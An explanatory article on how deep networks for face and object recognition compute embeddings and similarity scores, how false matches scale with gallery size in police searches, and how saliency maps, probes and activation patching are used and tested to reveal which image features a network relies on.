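# How deep networks represent people and objects, and how that knowledge affects human decisions

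## What does a recognition network compute, and where does a person decide?

A deep network for image recognition is a computer program that turns a picture into numbers through a long series of layers, each doing simple arithmetic on the output of the layer before it. Engineers choose the form of the arithmetic, and a training procedure adjusts its millions of constants, called weights, on a large collection of pictures until the outputs are right often enough. Nobody writes down the rules by which the network tells a cow from a camel, or one face from another. Such networks unlock phones and check travellers against their passports, and police forces use them to identify people in camera footage.

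*50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) traces the first fully automated face recognition system to Takeo Kanade in 1973. For about four decades after that, researchers designed by hand what a system should measure, at first the distances between points on a face and later its overall appearance and local patterns of texture. In the 2010s, networks began to learn from data what to measure, and accuracy rose steeply. But according to Kim and colleagues, a modern face network combines everything visible, including scars, expression and age, into one list of numbers, and it is hard to work out afterwards which of these features produced a match.

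### From pixels to an embedding

Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, set out a way of training face networks that researchers still use, and their set-up is a convenient one for following a single photograph. A first program finds five points on the face and uses them to align and crop the picture to 112 by 112 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that makes 37,632 numbers. The first layer of the network slides small grids of weights across the picture and computes, at each position, a weighted sum of the pixels under the grid. One grid may give a large sum wherever dark meets light along a vertical line, another wherever a patch has a certain colour. The next layer does the same to those sums, and so on through 50 or 100 layers, so that each number depends on a larger and larger part of the picture. (Many newer networks, the transformers, cut the picture into patches and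 mix information between patches instead.)

The network's final output is a list of 512 numbers called an embedding, also known as a template in face recognition. Training gives similar embeddings to pictures that the network treats as alike. A feature is a property of the image that the network's internal activity tracks, such as a texture, a part or the camera's angle to the face. None of the 512 numbers has to correspond to a feature that has a name.

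From the embedding, object recognition and face recognition go separate ways. To name an object, the network has one more layer, with a list of weights for each class it knows. It multiplies the embedding by each list and gets a score $z_j$ for every class $j$. A formula called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The output might be 0.92 for "cow" and 0.05 for "camel", with the rest spread over other animals. These probabilities always add up to one, so a network that has only animal labels divides all the probability among animals even when the picture shows a tractor.

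For faces a fixed list of classes is of little use, because the people whom a police force looks for were mostly not in the training data. The system therefore computes an embedding for a second photograph and measures how close the two lie. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings $a$ and $b$ when one pictures them as arrows from a common origin:

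$$\cos\theta = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity score is this number or a rescaled version of it, and the system reports a match when the score reaches a threshold.

A similarity score is not the probability that two images show the same person, and scores from different algorithms have no common scale. In *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests such algorithms, Grother (2026) gives the scores that several algorithms returned for the same two pictures of John Lennon, about five years apart. One algorithm returned 6803.72. Another, from 2025, returned 0.4118. Fewer than one in two million pairs of different people score that high with it, so the match is strong. An algorithm from 2014 returned a higher score, 0.562,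 but about two in a thousand pairs of different people score that high with it, and Grother lists the result as a failed match.

### How training shapes the embedding

In ordinary classification, every training picture has a label, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the softmax output for the correct class $y$. The loss is near zero when $p_y$ is close to 1 and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero.

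One can train a face network in the same way, with each person in the training set as a class. Deng and colleagues explain that this loss only makes the training identities separable. It doesn't require images of one person to lie close together, which a system needs in order to recognise people who weren't in the training set. One remedy, the triplet loss of the FaceNet system, compares three pictures at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else, and penalises the network unless the matching pair is closer together than the non-matching pair by a set distance. It works, but most random triplets are too easy for the network to learn anything from, and finding hard ones takes effort.

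ArcFace keeps the softmax and makes its task harder. It scales every embedding and every class's list of weights to a standard length, so that only angles count, and each list of weights then acts as a centre for one person's images. If $\theta_j$ is the angle between an image and the centre of person $j$, the loss for an image of person $y$ is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

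with a scale $s$ of 64 and a margin $m$ of 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The margin makes the image count as further from its own centre than it is. Take an image 40 degrees from its own centre and 70 degrees from the nearest wrong one. Without the margin, the softmax output for the right person is 1 to eleven decimal places and training has nothing left to correct. With it, the 40 degrees count as nearly 69, the output drops to about 0.8, and the procedure goes on pulling the image towards its centre. After training on up to several million images, the engineers throw away the layer of centres and keep only the part that produces embeddings.

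Most face networks still train with a variant of this loss. *FunFace* (2026) writes the three common variants as a single formula. SphereFace multiplies the angle by a margin, ArcFace adds a margin to the angle, and CosFace subtracts a margin from the cosine. More recent variants, including two described in *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints* (2026), adjust the margin for each image based on an estimate of its quality.

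Other networks learn without class labels. OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021, trained on about 400 million pictures paired with text from the internet. It has one network for pictures and one for text, and training raises the cosine similarity between each picture and its own text while lowering it for mismatched pairs in the same batch. To name an object, a user compares the picture's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cow" and picks the closest. DINO, which researchers at Facebook and their partners published the same year, uses pictures alone. Two copies of a network receive different crops of one picture, and training pushes the first copy to match the output of the second, whose weights are a slow running average of the first's. Neither method specifies which part of a picture is the object. CLIP's embedding can reflect anything that tends to appear with the words, and DINO's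 can reflect anything that two crops share, so either can include the meadow as well as the cow.

### One comparison or millions

Verification compares two images to determine whether they show the same person, as phones and passport gates do. Identification compares one picture, the probe image, with a gallery of stored images. Kim and colleagues divide identification into searches that assume the person is in the gallery and searches that must also be able to return no match. Police searches are the second kind, because a suspect may never have had a custody photograph taken.

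Grother describes two ways of setting up a search. In the first, the system returns a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight with the highest scores, however low those scores are. In the second, it returns only candidates who score above a threshold. The difference matters most when the person being searched for isn't in the database. A system with a fixed list then returns eight wrong people every time, so Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate at 100 percent, which only a human reviewer can reduce.

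A threshold helps, but how much depends on the size of the gallery. Suppose that one comparison in a million between different people scores above the threshold. (Engineers call this share the false match rate, FMR.) At a passport gate, an impostor with a stolen document has one chance in a million. Now let the same system, with the same threshold, search a gallery of $N$ = 19 million images for someone who is not in it. The UK's Police National Database is of this order: POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, puts it at over 16.5 million facial records. The expected number of wrong candidates above the threshold is

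$$N \times \text{FMR} = 19{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 19$$

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the chance of at least one false match in a search as $1 - (1 - \text{FMR})^N$, where FMR is the false match rate and $N$ is the number of comparisons. Here a false match is nearly certain, because the chance of having none is about six in a billion. To reduce the chance of a false match to one in a thousand, the system would need a false match rate of about one in 19 billion.

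This arithmetic assumes that a search consists of $N$ separate comparisons, each with the same false match rate. The figure of 19 depends only on the average rate being right, but the probability also depends on the comparisons being independent. NIST notes that a significant minority of algorithms do not search this way, and that some adjust their scores to keep the false alarm rate the same whatever the gallery size. The false match rate also varies between groups of people and with picture quality. A threshold that engineers tuned on good photographs can let through far more errors on poor ones. For example, one of Grother's slides shows a face of 32 by 24 pixels that gets a high score against a different person.

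The candidates that get through are also the hardest to reject. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) built galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 police photographs, computed ArcFace embeddings for all of them, and took the highest-scoring image of a wrong person from each gallery. Earlier measurements that they review found that the highest scores among wrong people rise as a gallery grows, since a bigger gallery holds better lookalikes, while scores for the right person stay about the same.

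### Cues that help and cues that mislead

A network can also give the right answer for a poor reason. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on associations between a label and an inessential attribute of the input, such as the background. A spurious cue is an inessential attribute that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not make that answer right. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue and fails on inputs where the cue and the right answer no longer occur together.

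If nearly all cows in a training set stand on grass and nearly all camels on sand, grass is a spurious cue for "cow". A network that answers "cow" whenever it finds grass has learned a shortcut, and it will misname a camel in a meadow. Ye and colleagues cite a real medical case in which networks meant to recognise pneumonia relied on metal tokens in the chest X-rays, which differed between hospitals. The same can happen with faces. If one person wears the same heavy glasses in every training picture, the network can group those pictures by the glasses alone. If it does this for enough people, it will give two strangers with similar frames too high a similarity score. Training does little to prevent this, because the usual loss is an average over the training data and does not depend on why an answer was right. A network tends to use a cue that is strongly tied to the label and easier to learn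 than the object itself.

A network can have good reason to use more than the object itself. If cows and camels are equally common, but 95 percent of cows and 5 percent of camels stand on grass, then a grass background alone makes a blurred shape 19 times as likely to be a cow as a camel, and a sensible person would use it too. In a region where half the camels graze on grass, the same background makes "cow" only about twice as likely, but a network trained on the earlier pictures still weighs it at 19 to one. Similarly, hair and glasses are good evidence of identity when an airline compares a passenger at the boarding gate with a picture from check-in an hour before, but poor evidence in a case from the UK government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), where police matched camera footage of a suspect to a custody photograph that was 14 years old. Whether a cue misleads depends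 on how the pictures in use differ from those in training, and the network has no information about that difference.

### Where people come in

Before the network computes anything, people decide whose pictures go into the gallery and choose the threshold. Grother describes the threshold as the system owner's way of implementing a policy. According to *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025), a system with a lower threshold misses fewer people who are in the gallery but wrongly identifies more people who are not. In the UK, the police choose the threshold. *Police use of facial recognition* reports that, at the setting two British forces use for live cameras, the system finds 89 percent of the people on a watchlist, and the chance of a false alert for a passer-by is at most one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 images. Under the simple assumption above, that is one false match in 60 million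 comparisons. At the same rate, a search of a gallery of 19 million would return an expected 0.3 wrong candidates instead of 19.

Someone can also lower the threshold after a search. Grother sketches a search with Clearview AI's software in which a threshold of 45 returns nothing and an optional second try at 42 returns two leads, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8. The pictures are the same in both searches, so whoever lowers the threshold is accepting weaker evidence.

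Next, an investigator picks the image to submit, perhaps one frame from minutes of footage. Unless a quality check stops it, the network will compute an embedding for a blurred or half-hidden face just as it would for a passport photograph, and the candidate list will look much the same. A reviewer then compares the probe with the candidates and may choose one or none. Argueta and colleagues recount that in the Michigan search that preceded the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, the list held 243 images and the examiner chose the one ranked ninth. At an automatic passport gate, nobody reviews an ordinary match, so people exercise judgement almost entirely by setting the threshold.

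The last decision is whether to act on a match by questioning or arresting the person, or by showing their photograph to a witness. At this point, police can consider evidence from outside the two pictures, such as where the person was at the time. Under an Indiana law that took effect in 2026, police who used face recognition to identify a suspect may not hold a lineup unless other evidence also supports the belief that this person committed the crime.

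## How can one tell which part of an image a decision depends on?

When a system gives two strangers a high similarity score, the score does not show whether it came from the shape of their faces, the lighting or a pair of glasses. The most direct way to find out is to change the picture and run the network again. Other methods use the network's weights to estimate what a change would do. Most of these produce a saliency map, a picture marking the image regions that the method rates as important for an output.

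### Hiding part of the picture

The simplest method is occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced for image networks. It covers one patch of the picture, usually with a plain square, and records how far the score falls. It then moves the square and repeats. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) writes the importance of a patch $p$ as

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus p})$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's score for the picture $x$, and $x_{\setminus p}$ is the same picture with the patch covered.

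Take a photograph of a cow in a meadow. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Covered region | Output for "cow" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.92 | |
| Sky | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Grass | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Muzzle | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Left horn | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Right horn | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Both horns | 0.61 | 0.31 |

In an image of a horned animal on grass, the network's decision depends most on the muzzle and hardly at all on the sky. It depends on the grass more than it should, which suggests a shortcut. It also depends heavily on the horns, but an ordinary occlusion map, made by covering one part of the image at a time, would show almost no effect for either one, because the other horn is still visible.

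The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, deals with this by averaging over the orders in which one could cover the parts. The left horn is worth 0.01 if the right one is visible and 0.30 if it isn't, so it gets the average, 0.155. The right horn gets the same, and together they account for the full 0.31. But the number of combinations doubles with each additional patch, so a real picture has too many to try. Occlusion tries only one combination per patch, the one where everything else stays visible. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, occlusion's result is biased whenever the contents of the patch and the rest of the picture depend on each other, as they do in almost any photograph.

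### Gradients and Grad-CAM

Occlusion needs a separate run of the network for every position of the square. A gradient map needs one run forward and one backward. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, define it as

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

where $S$ is the score. For every pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the score would change if someone altered that pixel very slightly. The calculation is the one that training uses, except that it stops at the pixels instead of at the weights.

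A gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes. If the output for "cow" is already 0.9999, small changes to the muzzle will barely move it, so the gradient there is close to zero even if the muzzle is decisive. A variant called integrated gradients reduces this problem by adding up the gradients along a series of pictures that runs from a blank image to the photograph. Another variant, guided backpropagation, produces crisp, detailed maps by discarding negative values at many points on the way back through the network.

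Gradient maps at the level of pixels have another weakness. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, computed guided backpropagation maps for a photograph of a dog and a cat, and the map for "dog" was almost the same as the map for "cat". Their own method, Grad-CAM, works at the last of the network's convolutional layers (the ones that slide small grids of weights across their input). The output of such a layer is a stack of small grids called feature maps, 14 by 14 cells each in the networks that they mainly used. Grad-CAM first computes how strongly each feature map $A^k$ affects the score $y^c$ of class $c$, by averaging the gradient over the map's $Z$ cells:

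$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

It then adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

That last operation, called ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If one feature map has high values over the cow's head, and higher values there would raise the score for "cow", the head is highlighted. A program enlarges the coarse grid to the size of the photograph and overlays it as a heatmap. For the picture of the two animals, Grad-CAM marked the cat for "cat" and the dog for "dog". The maps were very similar to those from occlusion and took far less computation.

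### Maps for a pair of faces

Grad-CAM starts from the score of a class, but a face comparison has only two embeddings and their cosine similarity. Methods built for classification therefore don't carry over directly, as Huber, Luu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation*. An area of one face also matters only in relation to the other face.

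Occlusion is easy to adapt to face verification, where a system checks whether two pictures show the same person. The xFace method, from *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification* (2022), hides one patch after another and measures the distance between the two pictures' embeddings each time. It marks an area as similar if hiding it increases the distance, and as dissimilar if hiding it reduces the distance. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that a system with a threshold of 0.40 gives pictures of two strangers a similarity score of 0.46. Hiding the glasses in both pictures lowers the score to 0.31, so the system no longer reports a match. Hiding the mouths instead raises the score to 0.49, so xFace marks them as dissimilar.

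Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2025), in *Found in Translation*, hide parts of the face that have names, such as the eyebrows or the lower lip, instead of square patches. They divide the face and its background into 13 or 30 such regions, remove one region from both pictures, and compute

$$\Delta S_n = g_n\,(S_{AB} - S_{A'(n)B'(n)})$$

where $S_{AB}$ is the original similarity score and $S_{A'(n)B'(n)}$ the score without region $n$. The weight $g_n$ is higher for regions that matter in many images. This makes the maps steadier, but it also means that they no longer show only the pair in question. A scar that decides one comparison and plays no part in most others will look less important than it was. An earlier version of the method, in *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification* (2024), also removed regions in combination, which can catch cases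 like the two horns.

When Doh and colleagues pasted a false mouth onto a face or removed its eyebrows, the maps changed, but they sometimes marked untouched areas as dissimilar too. They attribute this to the network processing a face as a whole, so that a new mouth can change how it represents the eyes. If so, the effect of hiding a region also depends on the rest of the face.

Huber and colleagues use gradients instead, in a method called xSSAB. For embeddings of length one, the cosine similarity is simply a sum of products, one for each of the 512 positions in the list:

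$$S = \sum_{n=1}^{512} a_n, \qquad a_n = E_n^A E_n^B$$

They divide the system's threshold by 512. With a threshold of 0.4, a product of at least 0.00078 counts as evidence for a match, and a smaller one as evidence against. They trace each group back to the pixels separately, then subtract one map from the other. However, the network doesn't require each position to contribute equally, and in *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) call this kind of threshold arbitrary. They also doubt that a map of dissimilar regions always makes sense, since it is hard to say which parts of two different people's faces should be most dissimilar.

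Researchers can test such maps on errors with a known cause. Huber and colleagues took pairs of photographs of the same person and pasted 27 small patches from a stranger's face onto one picture of each pair, which made the networks reject many of the pairs. They then restored the original pixels, five percent of the picture at a time, starting where a map marked the pair as most dissimilar. With a good map, the stranger's patches are replaced early, so the errors disappear quickly.

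A more common test removes areas of a face in the order the map ranks them and averages the similarity score as they disappear. A low average is good, because it means the map ranked the important areas first. Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, ran this test on ArcFace with photographs from a standard collection. A random map averaged 0.658, xSSAB 0.481 and xFace 0.282. The reverse test reveals the highest-ranked areas first, so a high average is good. There xFace averaged 0.787, but xSSAB averaged only 0.660, practically the same as the random map's 0.658. xFace was also much slower. It needed 2,260 runs of the network, or about a minute per pair on an ordinary processor, while xSSAB took half a second.

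### How maps mislead

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a map depends on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps at each stage. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a map that explains the trained network ought to change a great deal. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those from guided backpropagation hardly changed, however many layers were randomised. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues had proposed to get finer detail by combining Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation. Both methods gave maps that looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without any training. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in such a map may take it as evidence that the network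 used the bird.

In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the training pictures. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its label. The map from integrated gradients also kept the shape of the input, although many of the map's values changed sign.

Later work has weakened the case for using the randomisation test to rank methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked the right object, and its maps differed from those of a random network. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that maps of pure noise score very well on the test, since one noise map never resembles another. They also explained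 why a good map should partly survive randomisation. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the calm surface of a lake, the layers above them can't respond to it either, whether their weights are learned or random, so a faithful map leaves the lake blank in both cases. When they measured faithfulness by occlusion, guided backpropagation did clearly better than plain gradients, the reverse of their ranking in the randomisation test. A method is still suspect if its maps stay the same when the network is fully randomised, but a change in the maps is little evidence that the method is faithful.

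Testing saliency maps by occlusion has its own problem, because a photograph with a black square in it is unlike anything in the training data. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) summarises an argument by Bluecher and colleagues that the score may then fall because the picture is strange rather than because the square hides evidence. Zhang and Günther add that a black square creates sharp edges, which may themselves be features of some class, and that blurring may remove too little, since modern networks cope well with blurred pictures. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025), Cohen, Chefer and Wolf deleted, blurred or averaged randomly chosen pixels. The networks changed their answers, sometimes to bizarre ones, even though most of the content was still visible. Tests based on these pixel changes often failed to tell real saliency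 maps from random ones.

One remedy is to fill the gap with something plausible. Cohen and colleagues have an image generator repaint the marked area as the network's second choice of class, then check whether the network's answer changes to that class. This keeps the picture natural, but it works only for classes that the generator can draw, and if the area covers more than half the picture, the generator often just adds a second object. The result also depends on what fills the gap, so replacing a cow's muzzle with a camel's can give a different result from covering it with grey.

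Grad-CAM works without altering the picture, but it assumes that each cell of a feature map reflects the part of the photograph directly beneath it. Zhang and Günther tested this by changing the pixels in small steps until the value of one cell fell to zero, then recording which pixels had changed. In a shallow face network, these were mostly the pixels beneath the cell. In networks of 50 and 100 layers, cells at the top of the grid depended on pixels at the centre of the face. An enlarged Grad-CAM map of such a network can therefore mark the forehead when the evidence came from the nose. Their evidence for this consists of example pictures and relies on their own tracing method, but it is a good reason not to use a coarse map to infer precise positions.

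### A score made of local parts

All these methods try to reconstruct, after the fact, what a finished network did. Ozturk and colleagues instead build a network whose similarity score is a sum of local contributions from the start. Their RRFNet cuts a face of 112 by 112 pixels into overlapping patches, either 33 patches of 28 by 28 pixels or five of 56 by 56. The same network turns every patch into its own list of 512 numbers without access to the rest of the face, and the embedding of the face is the average of these lists. If $f_i^A$ is the list for patch $i$ of picture $A$, the cosine similarity becomes

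$$S = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j f_i^A \cdot f_j^B}{\left\lVert\sum_i f_i^A\right\rVert\,\left\lVert\sum_j f_j^B\right\rVert}$$

With the small patches, the top line has 33 × 33 = 1,089 terms, one for each pair of patches, so the map shows exactly how much each pair added to the score. It does not quite predict the effect of hiding a patch, because that would also change the bottom line.

Restricting a network in this way used to cost a good deal of accuracy. BagNet, an earlier design for object recognition that also sees only small patches, averaged 91.1 or 92.8 percent on seven face verification test sets, depending on the patch size. Ozturk and colleagues report the following figures for their own networks and for an ArcFace network that they trained on the same photographs:

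| Network | Average accuracy | Training time | Time per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (whole face) | 95.09% | 17 hours | 0.11 s, with no real map |
| RRFNet, 56-pixel patches | 95.46% | 49 hours | 0.21 s, map included |
| RRFNet, 28-pixel patches | 95.07% | 81 hours | 0.29 s, map included |

On average, the small patches barely reduced accuracy and the larger ones raised it slightly. The main drawback is longer training. On the hardest of the seven sets, accuracy fell by about a point with small patches, from 84.4 percent to 83.4. These figures are the percentages of test pairs that a network judged correctly. They don't show how the networks would compare at the very strict thresholds needed to search millions of images, where a small difference in the highest scores given to the wrong people could matter a lot.

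RRFNet also did better than xFace in the tests that remove or reveal marked areas, but its maps are harder to interpret than they look. The network compares every patch with every other, and in pairs showing the same person, a patch's closest counterpart was in the same position only 20 to 50 percent of the time. A high contribution from a patch around the left eye therefore does not necessarily mean that the two left eyes are alike. The maps also do not show what the network used from the patch, which could be the shape of the eye, the colour of the skin or the rim of the glasses.

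### Changing one property at a time

That limitation applies to every kind of saliency map. Selvaraju and colleagues give an example in which Grad-CAM highlights the cat, but the map is too coarse to show why the network labelled the image "tiger cat" and not another kind of cat. Guided Grad-CAM was meant to show the stripes, but it is one of the methods that failed the randomisation test.

To find out what a network used, researchers can make controlled stimuli, which are pictures that differ in a single known property, and observe how the output changes. Ordinary photographs don't allow this because their properties vary together. In most collections, people who look older also have different haircuts from people who look younger, and were photographed with different cameras.

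Xu, Garrod and colleagues, in *Using Psychophysical Methods to Understand Mechanisms of Face Identification*, used a 3D computer model to render 25 million pictures of 2,000 invented people, controlling the age, expression, viewpoint and lighting. After training on 60 percent of the pictures, a ten-layer network recognised the people in the rest with 99 percent accuracy. The researchers then trained the network on some people seen only from one side and on others seen only from the front or the other side, and swapped the views for the test. Accuracy dropped sharply, whereas swapping facial expressions in the same way did little harm. The network had not learned to recognise faces in general from a new angle, even though it had seen other people from that angle.

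They also separated each picture into five layers of detail, from fine to coarse, and showed the first network small, randomly placed spots of each layer. They recorded which visible spots went with correct answers and found that the network used fine detail in the eyebrows and nose, but only coarse information from the face as a whole. A heatmap from a predecessor of Grad-CAM marked roughly the same regions, but could not separate fine detail from coarse.

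### Do people and networks use the same facial features?

In *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) used the same kind of face model to compare networks with people. The model describes each face with two sets of numbers, one for its three-dimensional shape and one for its texture (the colours of its surface). The researchers trained five networks on about three million rendered pictures. Three learned to tell people apart, one with a triplet loss and two as classifiers. The other two were autoencoders, which compress a picture into a short list of numbers and try to rebuild the picture from it. One of these had to rebuild the face as seen from the front, whatever the angle of the original.

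Fourteen people took part in the main experiment. In each of 1,800 trials, a participant saw six random faces, chose the one most like a particular colleague, and rated the likeness from memory on a six-point scale. There were four such colleagues. For each participant, Daube and colleagues fitted linear formulas that predicted the ratings from a network's embedding, from the shape numbers alone, or from the texture numbers alone. They checked the predictions on trials they had not used for fitting.

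Shape, but not texture, predicted people's ratings. Among the networks, the autoencoder that rebuilt the front view predicted the ratings best, about as well as the shape numbers did. The better a network predicted the ratings, the more its predictions overlapped with the shape-based predictions on the same trials. Adding the shape numbers to the autoencoder's embedding did not improve the predictions, so the embedding already held the shape information relevant to the ratings.

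A much simpler model, a standard statistical compression of the raw pixels with no deep network, predicted the ratings almost as well as the autoencoders. This cast doubt on the conclusion, because the first experiment alone could have suggested that the pixel model also had a humanlike grasp of faces. Daube et al. therefore tested all the models on new pictures of the four colleagues, with heads turned by 30 degrees, aged to 80, or changed to the opposite sex, and compared the results with the answers of 12 new participants. The pixel model was slightly ahead on the aged faces, but it did badly on turned heads, where the best autoencoder stayed close to people's answers.

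The experiment shows that an embedding contains the shape information that people use, but it does not show that face recognition systems in general give that information the same weight in their own decisions. The networks that learned to tell people apart, which are the ones most like ArcFace, predicted the ratings less well than the autoencoders did. Daube and colleagues suggest that networks can learn to tell people apart using a few isolated features. The predictions also depended on a formula fitted to each participant, and attempts to get ratings directly from the networks, without fitting, failed.

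### Correlation, dependence and general rules

The comparison with people's ratings is thus evidence of a correlation between two sets of answers that both vary with shape. Because the researchers varied shape and texture independently, this correlation is much more informative than one from ordinary photographs, but it doesn't show how a network would behave if someone altered its use of shape.

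Occlusion shows that the score for one picture falls when a particular filling replaces a region. A gradient shows how the score depends on changes too small to see. Grad-CAM gives an approximate version of the same information, and RRFNet divides one score exactly among pairs of patches. Each result applies only to the picture tested. If covering the grass lowers the score for one picture of a cow, the network may use grass in all pictures of cows, or only in this one, where the cow's head is in shadow.

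Establishing a general rule about which cue a decision depends on requires many pictures in which only the suspected cue varies, and the rule holds only for the range those pictures cover. Doh and colleagues move toward such a rule by combining the rankings of facial regions over many images and then hiding the top-ranked regions in new ones, which moves the embeddings further than hiding regions at random. Such a ranking identifies only locations, so researchers also examine a network's internal activity directly, with tools such as linear probes and sparse autoencoders, to find out which features it has learned.

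## How can one find out which features a network has learned?

Each layer of a network turns a picture into lists of numbers. A transformer has one list, called a token, for each patch of the picture. It usually has one more, the CLS token, which gathers information from all the patches and is used to produce the final answer. Each position in a list is a unit, and a common size of transformer has 768 units per token. Researchers look for the properties of a picture that make these numbers rise and fall, and then for evidence that the network uses those properties.

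### Looking at single units

The simplest method is to pick one unit, run a large collection of pictures through the network, and look at the ten or twenty pictures that give the unit its highest values. If they all show striped animals, the researcher labels the unit "stripes". This label is a guess, because the unit may be responding to something else the pictures share, such as four legs or dry grass.

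Another method makes a picture instead of searching for one. It starts from random noise, computes how the unit's value would change with every pixel, nudges each pixel in the direction that raises the value, and repeats this hundreds of times. Computing how the unit's value would change works the same way as in a gradient map, but with that value in place of the class score. A synthetic image can contain stripes without legs or grass, so it can separate properties that always occur together in photographs. But without restrictions, the procedure tends to produce fine speckle that means nothing to a person. Researchers therefore add rules that favour smooth, natural-looking pictures, so the result partly reflects those rules.

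### Probes and concept directions

A network may also spread a property over many units, so that no single one reveals it. A linear probe looks for the property in all of them at once. To find out whether a layer holds information about stripes, a researcher collects pictures with and without stripes, records the activity $h$ for each, and fits weights $w$ and a constant $c$ so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + c)}}$$

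is close to 1 for the striped pictures and close to 0 for the others. If the probe also works on new pictures, the information is there in a simple form.

The weights of such a classifier also define a direction in the space of possible activity, which researchers call a concept direction. TCAV, a method from 2018, finds the direction $v$ that leads from random pictures to pictures of stripes, then computes how fast the score $y$ for a class such as "zebra" would rise if the activity moved slightly that way:

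$$\nabla_h\, y \cdot v$$

TCAV reports the share of zebra pictures for which a small shift in the network's activations toward a concept, such as stripes, raises the zebra output. Unlike a probe, it measures an effect on the output, but like any gradient, it describes only very small changes. Both methods also require the researcher to name the concept in advance, so researchers won't test for cues they don't suspect.

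### Information that the network does not use

A probe is a separate classifier, so it can pick up information that the network itself doesn't use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested this on a transformer that counts one to ten black shapes on an empty grid and gets every test picture right. They trained probes to read the count from single tokens at different layers of the 12-layer network.

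They also used a more direct test called activation patching. They ran the network on a picture with two shapes and on the same picture with one shape removed. They then copied the activity of one token from the first run into the same place in the second and let the second run continue. If the second run's answer changes from 1 to 2, the network uses something that this token contains.

In the last layers, a probe could read the count with over 90 percent accuracy from a patch containing a shape, but copying that patch's activity no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, probes were much less accurate on these patches, yet copying the token of a shape that was present in both pictures changed the answer from 1 to 2. Probes could also read the count from the CLS token from the middle layers on, but copying that token had an effect only in the last layers.

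Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the network has moved the count into the CLS token by the end, and that the copies left in the patches no longer affect anything. They found the same pattern in 20 pairs of pictures, but all the pictures showed simple shapes. Copying a single token can also miss information that the network reads from several tokens together.

The gap also occurs in a much larger system. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) examined Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. A probe could read vertical position from the model's activity with 94 percent accuracy, but the model correctly answered only 59 percent of questions about vertical position, where guessing would give 50 percent. Removing the relevant direction from the activity reduced the model's accuracy to chance. The model therefore used the information to some extent, but much less than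 a probe could.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) offers a statistical reason why a successful probe can point in the wrong direction: in a finite sample, even a direction that the network ignores will correlate slightly with the property by chance. Ordinary linear regression gives each independent direction a weight equal to its covariance with the property divided by its own variance. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the network uses direction A, which has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, and ignores direction B, which has a variance of 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.001. Then

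$$w_A = \frac{0.5}{1} = 0.5, \qquad w_B = \frac{0.001}{0.0001} = 10$$

The probe still predicts well because activity varies so little along B that B typically contributes only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, against 0.5 from A. But the probe points almost entirely along B, so pushing the activity in that direction would have little effect. A standard remedy, ridge regression, adds a constant to every variance. With a constant of 0.1, the weights on A and B become 0.45 and 0.01, and the probe points along A. *Pretty Linear Liars* found that ridge probes selected by the results of interventions were largely faithful to what the network used.

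### Why one unit responds to unrelated things

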